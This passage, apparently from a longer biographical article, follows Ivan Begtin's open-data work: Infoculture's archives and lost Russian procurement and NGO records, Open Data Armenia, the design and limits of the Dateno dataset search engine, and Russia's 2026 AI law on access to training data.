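Infoculture's databases copied official sources, so they were vulnerable to every closure. Procurement is the clearest case. Sanctioned state companies gained the right to keep purchases out of the official system, and recorded procurement fell from 11.5 trillion roubles in the first half of 2021 to 5.5 trillion in the first half of 2022, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sealing sanctioned Russian state companies procurement data skewed statistics* (2022). Even the Finance Ministry couldn't see the missing purchases. Purchases by government bodies rose from 4 trillion to 4.7 trillion roubles, so the drop came from the state companies. Goszatraty must have lost the same records, since it had no other source for them, but its core of state and municipal contracts should have survived.

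Another Infoculture site, Open NGOs, had entries for 741,602 non-profit organisations in 2020 and let users look up their founders. That year, founders' names disappeared from the official register of legal entities. Begtin told Meduza that the removal followed investigations linking some non-profits to people with ties to suspected corruption. He said it also hurt ordinary organisations, because a bank that can't see who founded a charity may refuse it a loan.

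When agencies stopped publishing data, Infoculture could still keep copies of what they had already released. It had set up the Russian National Digital Archive, or Ruarxive, in 2017 to save socially important websites and other digital material at risk of destruction. Infoculture's 2020 report describes preserving websites and scanning historically valuable paper documents. A related project begun that year, the State Archive of Russia, collected budgets, statistical yearbooks and audit results from the Russian Empire, the Soviet Union and modern Russia. A separate Infoculture portal on Russian-Cuban relations contains 33,000 digitised items, but the 2020 report gives no total for Ruarxive. On his GitHub profile, Begtin asks for volunteers to help with the archive and links to its code.

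To archive a website, a program typically downloads a page, follows its links and saves each file it reaches with the address and date. This works well for news articles and downloadable reports, but badly for a database that answers one query at a time, like the statistics service Begtin criticised in 2011, because there are no links to follow. A copy made in January 2022 preserves a series that an agency later deletes, including data for earlier years, which Russian agencies sometimes erased retroactively, but it doesn't include the figures for February.

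By July 2022, the urgent task was to save the work of newly banned media outlets before it disappeared. "We need to think of the historians that will study this era," Begtin told Meduza.

### Open records and private people

In 2019, after a decade of asking the state to publish more, Begtin criticized it for publishing too much. The distinction in his essay resolves most of the apparent conflict. Agencies publish contracts because the public has an interest in how the state spends money. Nobody needs a founder's passport number to judge whether the price was fair, so the public loses nothing when it is removed. The case of the former sole traders is less clear, but their contracts still show where public money went.

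A practical objection to the leak research is that describing exposed systems while the data are still online can help people misuse them. Begtin did go to the authorities first and waited about eight months. Russia lacked the safe reporting channel that his essay had recommended, or at least one that led to repairs, and because the regulator saw nothing wrong, publicity was the main way left to apply pressure.

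The names of non-profit founders are a harder case because they are personal data, and hiding them protects privacy, as hiding passport numbers does. Begtin's essay defines a leak as the release of what "should not" be disclosed, and in 2020 the state decided that founders' names should not be, so the essay offers no grounds for keeping them in the register. In the Meduza interview, he instead argued that banks need the names to assess borrowers and that investigators had used them to trace suspected corruption.

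## Dateno and public comment on AI, 2022 to 2026

Begtin's recent work is based in Armenia and covers data from well beyond Russia. An older profile on the developer site dev.to, written when the Accounts Chamber's spending portal was his latest project, describes him as from Moscow, while his Remote OK profile, under the username ibegtin, gives his location as Armenia. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Open Knowledge in Armenia*, he founded Open Data Armenia, is co-founder and chief technology officer of Dateno, and has worked for both Armenian and Russian IT companies.

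It is unclear who runs Infoculture now. The foundation calls Begtin its co-founder and mentions no current post, but the *Dateno* page on Product Hunt, a site where developers present new products, lists him as "CEO, Infoculture". Neither page has a date.

### Open Data Armenia

Open Data Armenia runs a data catalogue, teaches civil servants, researchers and journalists to work with data, and organises hackathons. According to its *We help develop the open data community in Armenia*, it covers the Armenian language and culture as well as the country. A foreign library's list of Armenian manuscripts would therefore fit in the catalogue.

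The project attributes the state of Armenian open data to the lack of a single platform, weak involvement by civil society, low demand, and a shortage of people with technical skills. It says many databases are available to the public but are not always complete or open. In Russia, by contrast, Begtin complained mostly about officials who withheld data or published it badly. The project doesn't list secrecy among the problems in Armenia, possibly out of tact, since it hopes to work with the authorities.

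Open Data Armenia also holds an annual contest. According to its *Project Updates*, the winners in March 2025 were projects on the ancient king Tigranes the Great, air quality and Armenia's birds. Open Data Armenia announced the country's third Open Data Day, to be held in Yerevan on 13 March 2026 (*Open Data Day Armenia 2026*).

### From catalogues to a search engine

In 2010, Begtin tried to gather Russia's government datasets in one catalogue and counted about 288. Dateno covers the whole world, and its makers started by listing data catalogues.

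It is uncertain how much Dateno draws on DataCrafter, an earlier project. On his GitHub profile, Begtin names DataCrafter as his current work, describes it only as "Data catalogs for Open data", and does not mention Dateno. According to the makers' launch note on Product Hunt, Dateno is built on the Common Data Index, an open-source registry intended to cover every existing data catalogue.

The undated launch note forecasts about 30 million records by the end of 2024, so it probably dates from that year. Dateno then had 10 million records and 13 search filters. The note gives the number of catalogues as "4.9", which must mean 4.9 thousand, an average of about 2,000 records per catalogue. Dateno's *Introduction*, an undated user guide, puts the index at "tens of millions of datasets" in thousands of catalogues, which is compatible with the forecast but too vague to confirm it.

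Begtin made Dateno with Vasily Burov, another co-founder of Infoculture, and Gleb Svechnikov, who developed the user interface. The Open Knowledge Foundation calls Dateno a startup, but the launch note lists no funders.

Dateno's makers argued for a separate search engine mainly on the grounds that a single search box doesn't work for datasets. PageRank, the method Google built its search engine on, scores a web page by its incoming links, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. In the standard formula, every page starts with the same small score and can gain more only through links, so 5,000 dataset pages with no incoming links would all score the same and couldn't be ranked. The makers reported that few dataset records have external links, so they concentrated on filters instead.

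### How Dateno finds a dataset

Dateno depends entirely on its registry of catalogues. It uses AI agents and human experts to search for and examine new catalogues. The registry is open data, which anyone may reuse if they credit the source. Begtin is the contact for the copy on the French state's data portal. According to data.gouv.fr's *Data portals registry datacatalogs* (2025), each entry includes the catalogue's name, owner, type, address, software and known APIs. The catalogues range from government portals and map services to scientific repositories and data marketplaces.

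The software and API fields are useful because many catalogues run on the same few software packages. A program that can request metadata from one catalogue can usually request it from others that use the same software. In his early procurement work, by contrast, Begtin had to deal with regional sites that had no common design. Dateno collects the metadata, checks for updates and converts each record into a "dataset card" with a standard layout.

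Conversion matters because publishers describe the same thing in different ways. One catalogue may record a dataset's country as "Armenia" and another as "AM", or put it in a field called "coverage". A filter for Armenia works on both only after a program has converted them to the same field and spelling.

Suppose a journalist wants to know how many hospital beds each Armenian province has, and two catalogues hold the figures. Their cards might look like this (both are invented):

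| Field | First catalogue | Second catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Hospital beds by province, 2015–2024 | Table 7.3 |
| Description | Beds in public and private hospitals | (blank) |
| Place | Armenia | Armenia |
| Subject | Health | (blank) |
| Format | CSV | CSV |
| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution | (blank) |

The journalist types "hospital beds", and Dateno compares those words with the titles and descriptions on its cards. The first dataset matches, probably along with hundreds from other countries. Filtering by place removes most of those, filtering by subject removes a furniture survey, and filtering by format leaves only tables that a program can read. The journalist then opens the card and downloads the file. A developer who needed the same figures in an app could use Dateno's API.

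"Table 7.3" never appears, even if its figures are newer, because Dateno doesn't parse the data files and so can't detect that the table is about beds. If the journalist had searched for everything about Armenia and then filtered by "Health", the blank subject field would probably have excluded the table again. A search for "hospital capacity" could miss both datasets, which is why Dateno advises users to think about which words a publisher would have put in the title. Someone searching in English for a dataset described only in Armenian presumably has the same problem.

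### What a good card can't guarantee

Dateno's guide suggests judging a dataset's credibility partly by who owns the catalogue. This is a sensible way to sort millions of records, but Begtin's own team found wrong supplier details in the Russian procurement register, even though it had an official owner, a legal mandate and fixed fields. Dateno uses only metadata, so it would not detect such errors. It might also miss a dataset whose publisher had disguised the title, as some Russian officials disguised their tenders.

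Licences are another weak point. A dataset found through Dateno isn't necessarily open data, because a search engine can't grant permission that the publisher never gave. In the example, the journalist could read "Table 7.3" and report its figures, but a company wanting to republish the whole table would have to ask. Dateno also warns that a publisher's conditions may restrict use. Some of the catalogues in its registry are marketplaces, where access may cost money.

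Dateno's goals of size and quality are also somewhat in tension. Its makers wanted the largest index of any dataset search engine, but they also promise a curated registry that keeps out "digital garbage", meaning poorly maintained or irrelevant datasets. Each new catalogue enlarges the index but also means more checking. Reviewing catalogues rather than individual datasets makes the work manageable but can let poor datasets through, because even a respected statistics office can have a few hundred abandoned tables among thousands of good ones.

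Dateno is also not a substitute for Ruarxive, Infoculture's digital archive. Once an agency deletes a file, a historian can use a description of it to work out what to look for, but can recover the figures only if somebody copied them beforehand.

### Where AI comes in

The search for new data catalogues is the clearest documented use of AI in Begtin's projects. An agent that finds an unfamiliar website has to work out whether it is a data catalogue, who owns it and whether it is worth indexing. Dateno doesn't explain how it divides these decisions between agents and people. The division matters because, at the average catalogue size in the launch note, wrongly rejecting or accepting a single catalogue would lose about 2,000 useful datasets or add as many unwanted ones.

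AI developers are also potential users. The registry has a category for machine learning catalogues, which list datasets for training and testing models. Developers face the same practical questions as the journalist, particularly whether the licence allows the intended use.

Begtin's public profiles and Dateno's guides contain no dated statement by him on training data, government use of AI, or AI law in Russia or the EU, though he may have discussed these on his Telegram channel or blog. His 2020 accusation that the Russian state was abusing citizens' data was about pandemic digital services, so it is not evidence of his views on AI.

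However, Russia's 2026 AI law deals with access to state data, one of his long-standing subjects. The Russian government published a first draft on 18 March and took comments until 15 April. On 8 July the State Duma passed a much narrower text, which covers only large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The upper house approved it, and it went to the president on 17 July, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

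The law lets developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories reserved for companies under Russian control, train on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely accessible. But the personal data law still applies in full to personal data in open sources, as the law firm Denuo points out in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer who collected passport numbers from a government website, like those Begtin found in 2019, would need a separate legal basis to use them.

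The law also requires the government to decide how developers of these models may obtain data from certain state information systems. This differs from open data because access depends on who controls the company. A Russian developer could therefore train a model on state records that journalists and researchers can't see.
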